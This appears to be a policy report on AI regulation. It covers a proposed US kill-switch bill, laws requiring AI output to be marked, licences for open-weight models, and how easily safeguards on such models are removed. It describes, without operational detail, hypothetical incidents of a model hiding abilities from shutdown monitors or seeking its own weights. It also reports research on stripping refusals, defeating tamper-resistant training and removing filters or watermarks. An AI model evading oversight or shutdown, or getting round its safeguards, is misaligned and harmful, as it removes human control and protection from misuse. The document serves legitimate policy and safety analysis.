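- the model behaves in a way its developer or operator didn't intend and causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage
- the model conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system
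- the model pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or getting hold of its own weights

After such an incident, the secretary of homeland security could order the company to take proportionate action, up to a full shutdown. The secretary would first have to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* points out that the company would carry out the order itself, because the Department of Homeland Security would have no access to its servers. The company would then have to confirm that it had complied, and officials would check through audits, system records or inspections. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours and could go to court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

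The bill doesn't require companies to demonstrate the shutdown before an emergency, although the department could add this to its rules. The department's voluntary standards for shutting down a model would be due after 180 days, 90 days later than the mandatory rules.

The bill would fine companies up to $2 million a day for general violations and up to $20 million a day for violations of its emergency provisions. The smallest company it covers earns $500 million a year from its model, or about $1.4 million a day, so the larger fine would be about fifteen times its daily revenue. For a company earning $50 billion a year, the same fine would be about 15% of daily revenue, which the company might tolerate for a few days.

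#### What the thresholds leave out

The bill applies to a model only if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at current American cloud prices, the company offers the model to others, and the company earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts personal, academic and non-commercial uses.

These conditions could exclude some of the models that worry the sponsors. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so it had no revenue in 2025. Unless the department counted revenue from earlier Claude models, the bill would not have covered it during the June dispute. Any company's new model would have the same exemption until at least the January after its release.

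The computing threshold would also exclude more models as prices fall. If one AI chip costs $2 an hour, then $100 million pays for 10,000 chips for about seven months. If the price halves, the same training run costs $50 million and falls below the threshold. The department would have to update the definitions every year, so it could correct both problems.

The two incidents the sponsors cite might not trigger the emergency power, even if they involved a covered model. The Hugging Face breach began in an internal test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers incidents outside structured testing and models offered to others (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). In the Fable 5 case, researchers had found a weakness, but nobody had reported serious damage. Officials could call that a covered incident only by reading "a goal its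 developer didn't intend" very broadly.

The bill mostly does not cover open-weight models. A developer that published a model and also sold access to it could be covered, but it could switch off only its own copy. Another company hosting the model would be covered only if its own revenue met the threshold. When the department updates the definitions, it must consider how developers make weights available. The new definitions could cover more companies, but those companies still could not switch off copies on other people's computers.

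#### The arguments for and against

Supporters argue that no law guarantees that the largest developers can shut down their own systems. Mark Beall, who runs the advocacy group AI Policy Network, compares the requirement to brakes, which let people drive faster. Lieu's office cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but those voters weren't choosing between this bill and other ways of doing the same thing.

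Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026). He thinks the government is very unlikely to use the power quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. The June suspension shows that officials can get a commercial model switched off within a day, but his point still applies to an attack that takes minutes, because the secretary would first have to consult two other officials and establish that an incident had already happened. For such attacks, the useful part of the bill would be the duty on companies to be able to stop their own models.

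Thierer also warns of a "false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's standard and stop there instead of competing to be safer. That would be a serious problem for a detailed rule about filters, but less of one for a rule requiring a shutdown capability, because a company can meet that standard and still compete on everything else.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. He becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January, which should help him reintroduce the bill if it fails.

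### Marking what AI produces

The European Union, California and China already require AI companies to mark their output. A mark can help a woman prove that a sexual image of her is fake, but it doesn't prevent a neighbour from making one. Because the software marks every picture, it avoids the hardest part of filtering, which is working out which pictures are harmful. A regulator can test the software by making a picture and looking for the mark.

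Some marks are visible, such as a caption. Others are meant for machines to read. Companies usually store these either as metadata, which is information saved in the file alongside the picture, or as a watermark, which is a faint pattern in the picture itself. A screenshot discards the metadata. A good watermark survives screenshots and compression, but someone who tries to remove it often can.

#### The European Union

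Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can detect it as artificial. The mark must be as effective and robust as technically feasible, taking account of cost. Systems that only help with standard editing are exempt. People who use AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose that it is one.

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output. National authorities enforce it with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act exempts many open-source systems from its other duties, but not from Article 50. Under the first draft of a voluntary code of practice, developers of open-weight models would train the watermark into the weights. Users can't remove such a watermark by deleting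 a line of code, though they might weaken it through fine-tuning.

#### California

California's SB 942, signed into law in 2024, covers anyone who makes a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than a million monthly users. The company must put a hidden disclosure in every image, video and audio file that gives the company's name, the system's name and the time of creation. The disclosure must be very hard to remove, as far as technically feasible. The company must also offer users a visible label and provide a free tool for detecting its own content, but it doesn't have to mark text.

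A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the law's start to 2 August 2026. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so a violation that lasted a year would cost about $1.8 million.

A company that licenses its system to others must require them by contract to keep the system's ability to add the marking. If it learns that a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must stop using the system. This could work well against an identifiable business that has signed a contract. But a developer will rarely find out that an anonymous user has removed the marking from a downloaded model, and revoking the licence doesn't delete the file.

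AB 853 partly addresses this. From 1 January 2027, websites that offer model weights or source code for download may not knowingly make available a generative AI system that doesn't mark its output. From the same date, large online platforms must detect marks in users' posts and show people that information. A website that never checks the models people upload could argue that it didn't know their output was unmarked, so the effect of the download rule will depend heavily on how courts interpret "knowingly".

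#### China

China's Cyberspace Administration and three other agencies issued labelling rules in March 2025 that took effect on 1 September 2025. Companies that offer AI generation to the public must add a visible label to many kinds of content and put machine-readable information in the file, including the provider's name or code and a number for the item. A user can ask for a version without the visible label but must accept responsibility for labelling it, and the company must keep a record for at least six months.

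The Chinese rules go further than the other two in assigning duties to everybody who handles the content. Social media platforms must check files for the hidden information and tell viewers when they find it. If the information is missing but a platform detects other signs of AI, it must label the content as suspected AI content. App stores must ask whether an app generates content with AI and check its labelling. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove labels or supply tools for doing so. The rules set no fines, so the authorities apply penalties from existing laws.

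These duties fall on online services, not on developers who publish model weights. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home can make unmarked pictures but has to declare them when posting them, and the platform might detect them even if the person doesn't.

### The main instruments compared

This is how the instruments stood on 4 December 2026:

| Instrument | Who is bound | Required function | How officials check | Penalty | Open-weight models |
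|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text (not law) | Designers and exporters of data-centre AI chips | Evidence that chips sent abroad haven't gone to a forbidden country | Audits, company statements or location checks | Export-control penalties | Not addressed |
| AI Kill Switch Act (in committee) | Companies earning $500 million from a hosted model that cost over $100 million in computing | Ability to cut off users or stop the model | Audits and inspections after an order | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million under an emergency order | Only copies that a covered company hosts |
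| June 2026 export-control order (lifted) | Anthropic | No access for foreign nationals | Not published | Export-control penalties | Not tested, since both models were hosted |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 (in force) | Providers of generative AI systems | Machine-readable mark | National authorities | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Covered |
| California SB 942 (in force) | Makers of systems with over a million monthly users | Hidden mark, optional visible label, detection tool | State and local government lawyers can sue | $5,000 per violation per day | Download sites covered from January 2027 |
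| China's labelling rules (in force) | AI services, platforms, app stores and users | Visible label and hidden information | Regulators, with checks by platforms and app stores | Set by other laws | Services that run them are covered, publishing weights is not |

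## Can a licence bind whoever runs the model?

California makes some AI companies write its marking rule into their licences, but many developers of open-weight models had already been adding their own restrictions since 2022. Once a developer has published the weights, it can't filter requests or close accounts. It can still attach a licence, which costs almost nothing and in theory applies to each later user of the file.

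### The lists of forbidden uses

The open versions of Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) let people use, change and share a model for free as long as they avoid a list of forbidden uses. The research project BigScience helped write Open RAIL-M, the version for models, and the makers of the image generator Stable Diffusion used the same kind of licence in 2022. Image generators then became the most common kind of model with such a licence, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses* (2024).

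*New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes a website that generates these licences. Each licence includes ten standard restrictions, and users can add up to 15 more. People made 308 licences with the site in about 14 months. The wording varies, but many of the bans are similar. Stable Diffusion 2's licence, for example, forbids using the model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others", which would cover making a sexual image of a neighbour.

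Meta puts its restrictions in a separate acceptable-use policy, which the Llama licence makes part of its terms. The policy for Llama 2 bans using the model to harass people, help with violence or terrorism, impersonate someone without consent, or practise law or medicine without a licence. When the US government asked in 2024 about the risks of open models, Meta cited this policy as one of its safeguards.

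Developers also try to make each recipient pass the terms on. In 2025 Google's terms for its Gemma models required anyone who shared a model, or a modified version, to include a copy of the agreement. Open RAIL-M goes further by requiring a company that fine-tunes a model and publishes the result to put the same restrictions into its own licence. Any company that fine-tunes and publishes that version must do the same.

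### Does anyone own the weights?

Software licences are enforceable mainly through copyright. Copying a program without permission is infringement, so the owner can attach conditions to the permission and sue anyone who ignores them, including people who never signed anything. A US appeals court enforced an open-source licence in this way in 2008. But copyright covers only conditions tied to the owner's rights, such as how people copy the work, and other terms are ordinary contractual promises.

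Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that developers probably have no copyright in their weights. American law requires a human author, and a training program sets each weight automatically. The developer chooses the data and the method, but Henderson and Lemley think this is similar to prompting an image generator. The US Copyright Office treats such prompts like instructions to a commissioned artist, which don't make the person giving them the author. Copyright also doesn't cover methods of operation, and weights mostly specify how to carry out a calculation.

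A developer could argue that copyright protects weights just as it protects compiled programs, which are also long strings of numbers that nobody typed. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler translates code a programmer wrote, whereas weights aren't translated from anything a person wrote. The code that runs the model is probably copyrighted, but users can easily run the weights with different software.

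In March 2025 the D.C. Circuit confirmed that copyright requires a human author, in a case about a picture whose owner had named a machine as its only author. The court didn't consider model weights, and Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, still found no settled precedent on them. The law is uncertain in Europe too. The Austrian law firm Schönherr, in *Licences for local AI models* (2025), doubts that trained weights are original enough for copyright, since no programmer chose them.

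### Who agreed to the terms?

If copyright fails, the developer has to rely on contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. American courts usually enforce terms that a user has clicked to accept, but not terms that are only posted on a website. The official download pages for Llama and Stable Diffusion now require a click. But someone who accepts the terms can upload the file elsewhere, and people who download that copy may never see them. Henderson and Lemley say users regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing.

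The developer might be able to sue the person who uploaded the copy, if it can find them. To sue anyone else, it has to prove that a contract exists. Schönherr points out that a user has little reason to admit to one.

Courts may also refuse to enforce terms that a user did accept. Contracts are a matter of state law in the United States, and federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. Judges disagree about when this happens:

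- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a simple contract between two parties isn't equivalent to copyright, because it binds only those parties. Many courts follow this.
- In 2022 the Second Circuit rejected a claim by Genius, a song-lyrics website, whose terms forbade copying. Genius accused Google of taking its transcriptions, but it didn't own the lyrics, and the court found that it was really trying to control copying.
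- In 2024 a federal judge in California, William Alsup, stopped the social network X from using its terms against a company that collected public posts. He said X would "entrench its own private copyright system" over material it didn't own.

The last two rulings most endanger terms that forbid training competing models on a model's output. Bans on harmful uses have a better chance of being enforced, and this is the strongest reply to the case against model licences. A ban on impersonating people protects privacy and a ban on writing malicious code protects public safety, so neither is mainly about copying. Alsup said that state privacy laws should survive, and Henderson and Lemley see strong reasons to enforce terms of this kind, though they warn that Alsup's approach could threaten even these. Meta might well win a suit against a company that clicked to accept Llama's terms and then used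 the model to impersonate people. But the same argument wouldn't help Meta against someone who got the weights from a stranger.

Developers can't easily rely on hacking law either. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed the main federal statute, so people with lawful access to a computer don't violate the law merely by misusing that access. Henderson and Lemley conclude that removing a nudity filter from a downloaded image model wouldn't count as hacking.

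### What Open RAIL-M leaves unclear

Even a valid contract has to specify who owes what to whom. The lawyer Kyle Mitchell, in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary*, found gaps in two of the licence's central clauses.

The first clause requires anyone who passes the model on to include the restrictions "as an enforceable provision" in their own agreement, but it doesn't specify who may enforce that provision. Suppose BigScience publishes a model, a company improves it, and somebody uses the improved version to harass a stranger. Mitchell couldn't tell whether BigScience or the stranger could sue the harasser, or whether the company that improved the model would have to.

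Under the second clause, the company must require its users "to comply" with the restrictions. Mitchell would have written "agree to comply", because a contract requires agreement. A company could arguably satisfy the clause by posting a notice, in which case its users might not be bound. The clause also doesn't specify whether the company has to threaten or sue people who break the rules.

These problems are fixable. Mitchell suggests that a stronger licence could clearly bind users, require each company to enforce the terms and report suspected violations to earlier developers, and let victims sue. Enforcing it would still depend on finding the person responsible.

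### The conflict with open source

Many programmers object to use restrictions on principle. Free-software advocates believe people should be able to run a program for any purpose, and the Open Source Definition, which most of the industry accepts, forbids licences that discriminate against fields of work. A licence that bans medical advice or military use therefore can't be open source, even if the ban is sensible.

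Combining an open-source licence with a separate list of restrictions causes legal trouble. Chae and colleagues examine the Apache 2.0 licence, the most common one among popular models. It grants broad rights without conditions on use, doesn't require users to accept it, and lists all the conditions for redistributing the work. A separate usage policy has no obvious place in it. Alibaba publishes such a policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. But most Qwen models have an Apache licence, and neither the licences nor the models' description pages mention the policy, so a user who follows the licence would have no reason to know that the policy exists.

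### What happens to the terms downstream

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) compared the licence labels on existing models with those on new models made from them. The licence changed in 15% of the 320,065 cases it examined, mostly from a restrictive licence to a more permissive one. The Gemma licence most often became Apache or MIT, neither of which restricts use.

Licences are far less likely to survive when people build a model into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that AI-specific licences, such as RAIL and Llama's, survived this step only 4.2% of the time. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence with use restrictions, but of the 321 applications built on it that had a known licence, 314 had dropped its licence. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), an earlier audit by the same group, found a survival rate of 0.4%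 in a different sample.

These figures probably overstate how often people break the licences. Many applications contain only code that names a model, and each user's computer then downloads the weights from the original page. The application's author may never have distributed the model, so a different label on the code doesn't necessarily breach the model's licence. But the application's users may never see the licence terms, which makes it harder to argue that they agreed to them.

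Carelessness seems to explain much of the loss of RAIL terms. Permissive licences require little more than a copy of the licence and a copyright notice. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* that 95.8% of models with permissive labels lacked the licence text. When a model did include the proper notices, only 5.75% of applications kept them. People who ignore conditions this easy to meet are probably not dropping RAIL terms because they object to the restrictions.

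None of these studies measured whether anyone had used a model for a forbidden purpose. McDuff and colleagues, who support the licences, call tools for detecting violations "severely lacking". Hidden fingerprints, like those in OML 1.0, could show which model a public service runs, but not what its customers do with the results.

### Who has enforced a licence?

As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over its responsible-use terms, despite clear evidence of misuse. Meta sent copyright notices to websites hosting unofficial copies of its first Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices.

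Cost is one reason for this, but AI companies also have a reason to avoid a ruling. Many train their models on material collected from websites whose terms forbid it. A ruling that such terms are binding could expose a developer to legal claims over its own training, while a ruling that they aren't would remove the remaining legal threat behind its licence.

Hugging Face has enforced a licence without going to court, which it could do because it hosted the model file. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how the site removed a fine-tuned model connected with singing and China's leader, Xi Jinping. Staff cited a licence on one of the model's components, which they read as forbidding political uses.

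In 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that used modified open models to make fake nudes. The suit relied on a state law against unlawful business practices, so it didn't matter whether the operators had accepted a licence. Henderson and Lemley think governments should generally use statutes to decide which uses are forbidden.

### The move to permissive licences

Some leading developers have dropped their restrictions. DeepSeek used a custom licence with a list of forbidden uses for its early models and later moved to the MIT licence, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*. Nvidia has replaced its own licence wording with OpenMDW, a permissive licence from the Linux Foundation. Version 1.1, released in May 2026, requires little beyond attribution.

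Chae and colleagues found that 61.4% of the 500 most-downloaded models had permissive licences, while 21.2% had an acceptable-use policy. But in a May 2026 survey that TechTarget cites, half of the 40 models with published weights were classed as "weights available", a category whose terms can restrict use.

Commercial customers have probably encouraged the change. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at the software company Red Hat, told TechTarget that custom licences often contain elaborate restrictions that are "difficult to interpret". A company's lawyers may prefer an Apache-licensed model even if the company does not intend to do anything the custom licence forbids.

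### Firms with lawyers

A licence does affect companies like these. The law firm Cooley, in *Unlocking the Weights*, advises businesses considering an open-weight model to treat the licence as the first legal question. It advises them to confirm that the licence allows the planned use, check again if their product changes, and trace the licensing history of any model that someone else has modified. An insurer or a large customer may ask for the same checks. Lawyers who do this work will usually advise following a restriction even if a court might not enforce it, because a dispute would cost more than choosing another model.

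Mitchell makes a similar point about deterrence. A credible legal threat can deter people without a lawsuit, at least those who read the terms, are easy to find and have something to lose. Meta's policy could therefore keep a bank from using Llama to give unsupervised financial advice, but it would have little effect on an anonymous operator of a nudification site.

Licences also work better when a company rents an open-weight model from a host. The customer's contract with the host can include the developer's restrictions and let the host close the account if the customer breaks them. The host may also have its own agreement with the developer.

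Even so, these firms have more freedom than the makers of disc players, who couldn't make a lawful player without the licensing body's keys. A company that dislikes Llama's terms can download a model with an Apache licence instead.

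## What happens when anyone can run the weights on their own software?

Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can avoid a required filter by running the model with a different program, as easily as a company can avoid a licence by choosing a different model.

### Why the filter doesn't come with the weights

A model's weights are a file of numbers, and a filter is separate software. Many programs can load the same file, including llama.cpp, vLLM and Ollama, whose code anyone can read and change. A government could order their developers to add a filter, but many of them are volunteers in other countries, and a single altered version without the filter would be enough for everyone who wanted to avoid it. The FCC faced the same problem with open-source television receivers.

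Stability AI's August 2022 release of the image generator Stable Diffusion included code that checked each finished picture for nudity and blocked what it found. Users turned the check off by changing a few lines.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has the model can trivially disable filters that run outside it. They still think developers should publish filters alongside the weights, so that honest businesses that want them can use them.

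The developer also can't recall a model after releasing its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Outside evaluation found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with more than three million downloads a month. OpenAI could stop offering that file, but it couldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), by the Chinese developer Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI, calls such releases "one-directional", because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't withdraw them once they are public.

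The same framework warns that users can remove marking, including watermarks that developers have trained into the weights. This matters for the marking laws in Europe and California. Developers can keep control by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to approved machines, but then they haven't published the model.

### How quickly people can remove refusals

Unlike a filter, the refusals a developer trains into a model are part of its weights. The Financial Times, working with the AI security company Alice, removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes with a free program and no specialist hardware, according to its story republished in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026). The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 gave advice on using poison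 gas and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

Google replied that this is "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and that it tests its models thoroughly before release. The program's author told the FT that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which others had downloaded 13 million times. He also said he had removed the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

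The newspaper's test was a demonstration on a few models. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) systematically tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights, including five that researchers had hardened against tampering. They applied nine kinds of tampering to each model. For each combination of model and tampering, they tried 40 settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers, as long as the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge exam. This condition matters because a model that complies with every request but has lost much of its knowledge isn't much use to a criminal.

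A grader scored the answers from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering, and the ordinary models with seven or eight billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. Larger models were no more resistant in smaller trials, where one with 32 billion weights reached 0.88 and one with 70 billion reached 0.93.

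People can also weaken refusals by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless material made models more willing to answer harmful requests. A hospital that trains an open-weight model on its own records could weaken the model's refusals without noticing, and a law that requires testing only the developer's original version would not catch the change.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of the non-profit lab EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and Oxford, reviewed earlier attempts to make models resist retraining. It similarly found that people could consistently undo these protections with a few hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. Each step adjusts the weights slightly after the model has processed a batch of examples, and a few hundred steps take little time on a rented chip.

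The 2026 International AI Safety Report recommends that developers test how much harm a model could do before they publish it, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR republished by WXXI News. The report also suggests that sites hosting models restrict those trained for harmful purposes.

### Thousands of republished models

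Most people who want a model without safeguards don't have to remove the safeguards themselves, because others publish models with them already removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted such models on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 originals, whose safeguards somebody had deliberately removed, and 8,164 repackaged copies, or about 2.4 for each original. Other users had compressed most of the copies to run on ordinary computers.

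Taking down a model has less effect once people have copied it to other accounts and sites. One Hugging Face account had published 936 repackaged models. The account's profile and models disappeared from the site after 10a Labs had finished collecting data, but 10a Labs says copies persist elsewhere.

Publishing altered models has also become easier. Before November 2025, people released about 89 new originals a month. Over the next four and a half months, after a program that automates the work came out, they released about 338 a month.

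Other counts differ because researchers include different models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 models without safeguards among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, and the site had flagged only 16.5% of them as unsuitable for some audiences. NPR reports more than 6,000 models altered by one popular technique, up from about 600 in 2024. 10a Labs used an AI model to sort its results and didn't check a sample by hand, so its totals could be off by a fair amount, but every count shows growth.

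Much of the use may be harmless. 10a Labs also found 1,643 published applications that used or recommended these models. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious, such as tools for fraud or writing malware. The largest group was general chatbots. Some people do security research and want a model that doesn't refuse their requests, and others want one because they dislike a company deciding what they may ask.

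These counts mostly concern text models. For images, Casper and colleagues cite research finding that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

### Training a model to resist tampering

If the person running the model controls all the software, any limit has to be built into the weights. In tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attack before release. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on forbidden material, measures what the copy learns, and adjusts the original so that the same fine-tuning would teach it less. It repeats this many times while also training the model to keep its ordinary abilities.

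The inventors of these methods have reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When outsiders test the methods, the best have lasted several hundred steps, according to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite. Inventors usually test against the attacks their method was built for, while outsiders can try others.

Hossain and colleagues rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Four left the two chat models within 0.04 of their undefended harmfulness scores. Two others cut one model family's score on the knowledge exam from around 40% to under 10%, and the tampered models still gave harmful answers. The seventh, TAR, did slightly better on one model. TAR's inventors had published an earlier version that lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's exam score from about 45% to 18% before any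 tampering.

The best result came against a deliberately weak attacker, limited to 64 steps and training data that was only 2% harmful. When tuned for this attack, a defence called Booster cut one model's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07, but another's only from 0.56 to 0.41. Against the full attack, both defences tuned this way had harmfulness scores of 0.82 or higher. A defence like Booster could therefore help against accidental damage or a weak attack, which is still some use to a developer whose customers fine-tune models for honest reasons.

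### Unlearning

Unlike tamper-resistant training, which is meant to protect refusals, unlearning is meant to remove the ability itself. The developer trains a finished model to do badly on a chosen topic, while also training it on everything else so that it doesn't get worse overall.

A model that does badly on a topic can still learn it quickly, as Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*. Fine-tuning changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is how much a small change in that weight would improve the answer. Ordinary unlearning makes the answers worse but doesn't control the gradients.

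A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows the difference. Its output is *a* × *b*, and the forbidden ability is an output of 1:

- Model A has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. Its output is 0.
- Model B has *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.01. Its output is also 0.
- A change in *a* alters A's output a hundred times as much as B's, so fine-tuning moves *a* a hundred times as far in A. Each unit of that movement then counts for a hundred times as much.
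- After one small step, A's output has therefore risen 10,000 times as much as B's.

Someone testing the two models before release would find them equally ignorant.

Li and colleagues tested this with facts about invented authors, which a small model had never encountered. They applied four unlearning methods to the model, then fine-tuned it on other facts about the same authors. A measure of how much of the facts they could extract from the model rose from 0.112 to 0.326 with one method and from 0.032 to 0.257 with another. The model still learned, though less than it would have without unlearning.

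Their own method also makes *b* small, in the toy model's terms. It finds the units that change most when a copy of the network learns the topic, and pushes them into a range where almost no training signal passes through. It resisted later fine-tuning better than the older methods on several model families. But learning is hard to block completely. In a preliminary experiment, blocking the training signal through the most sensitive 10% of units reduced what the model gained by only about 24%.

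O'Brien and colleagues tested a related method, circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous text. The protected model failed to answer questions about dangerous biology even when the prompt contained the answer, a test that defeats other protections. But fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, so an attacker wouldn't need dangerous material to remove the protection.

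### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also keep the knowledge out of a model by removing documents about a topic before training. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon, using harmless test questions as a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their filter looked for suspicious terms, and in one version a small classifier then reviewed part of the material it caught. The strictest version removed 8% to 9% of the documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the models did as well on other subjects as models trained on unfiltered data.

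The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier protections withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia didn't bring the dangerous knowledge back either. The main weakness was that the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Supplying it there and also fine-tuning the model defeated every defence O'Brien and colleagues tried, including filtering and circuit breaking together. They point out that someone who can already find the information gets limited extra help from a model that repeats it.

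Running the 10,000 steps that the filter resisted doesn't cost much. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that the computing needed to undo this filter costs under $100. This assumes the attacker already has a suitable set of documents, which could cost more than the computing. O'Brien and colleagues note that the researchers who made the stand-in documents and questions spent over $200,000 on them, and that dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

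Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, then studied a case where the missing data is easy to get. Protein language models learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in text, and developers usually publish their weights. The team trained models of up to three billion weights without any proteins from viruses. These models did worse on viral proteins and about as well on others, and the difference grew with model size. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for $47 to $79 of computing, even for the largest model.

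#### Results from 2026

Two 2026 projects found more effective ways to keep unwanted abilities out of a model. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) removes individual words and pieces of words from the training data instead of whole documents, so the model loses less harmless text. This method removes the unwanted ability with less damage to other abilities and works better on larger models, but the paper warns against relying on it alone.

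Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further by using some of the removed documents as lessons in what not to learn. They trained models on filtered text, and after every 50 steps they took one step that made the model worse at predicting the removed documents. Medicine stood in for a dangerous topic. They then counted how much medical text an attacker needed before a model predicted such text as well as an unfiltered one. The numbers below are in millions of tokens:

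| Weights in the model | Documents filtered | Tokens filtered | Unlearning after training | Suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, an attacker had to do about 20 times as much work against suppression as against document filtering, but only 1.5 times as much against unlearning after training. Suppression's advantage grew with model size, which is encouraging because the models people worry about are hundreds of times larger. But 2.09 million tokens is roughly 1.5 million words, or about 0.01% of the text used to train the model, and an attacker could collect that much on most subjects in an afternoon. Suppression also made the models somewhat worse at biology, the subject closest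 to medicine.

Filtering doesn't always work. OpenAI removed dangerous material from the training data of its gpt-oss models, but Casper and colleagues cite a test that found the filtering ineffective. They suspect that results depend heavily on how the filtering is done, and developers rarely publish how much they removed. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the FT that a model without such knowledge might also fail to recognise malicious requests.

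### Why omission doesn't stop the neighbour's picture

Filtering training data seems to work for some kinds of harm and not for others. O'Brien and colleagues cite other teams' models, trained without toxic text, that were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. They hypothesize that this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, while rudeness or a willingness to help with anything requires no particular facts. Casper and colleagues read the evidence similarly. Removing knowledge of a whole scientific field seems to last, but removing simple tendencies or narrow topics does not.

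Generating a naked picture of a neighbour requires little specialised knowledge. The model has to draw a body, keep the face recognisable, and match the light and the background. It needs the same abilities for swimwear advertisements, medical illustrations, portraits and photo repairs, so a developer who removed them all would no longer have an image generator.

The developer can leave pictures of naked people out of the training data, as the preamble to the European regulation suggests. Stability AI did this with Stable Diffusion 2.0 in November 2022. Users complained that it drew people badly, and the company loosened the filter in the next version a few weeks later. Filtering the data does make the unmodified model worse at drawing nudity, which would stop someone who doesn't know how to change it. But someone who wants to restore the ability can easily find adult pictures online to train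 it on. Restoring knowledge of dangerous biology is harder, because few people could choose the right documents.

The developer also cannot keep out the neighbour's likeness by filtering the training data, because the user supplies it in an attached photograph. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could likewise use information from the prompt.

### What the largest open models need

A leading open-weight model probably won't fit on a home computer. Z.AI has released a model with a trillion weights, which fill 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 13 of them just to hold the model. Compressing each weight to half a byte cuts this to seven, but usually makes the model somewhat worse. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that well-resourced groups pose most of the risk of misuse from the largest models, because running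 and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing and skill.

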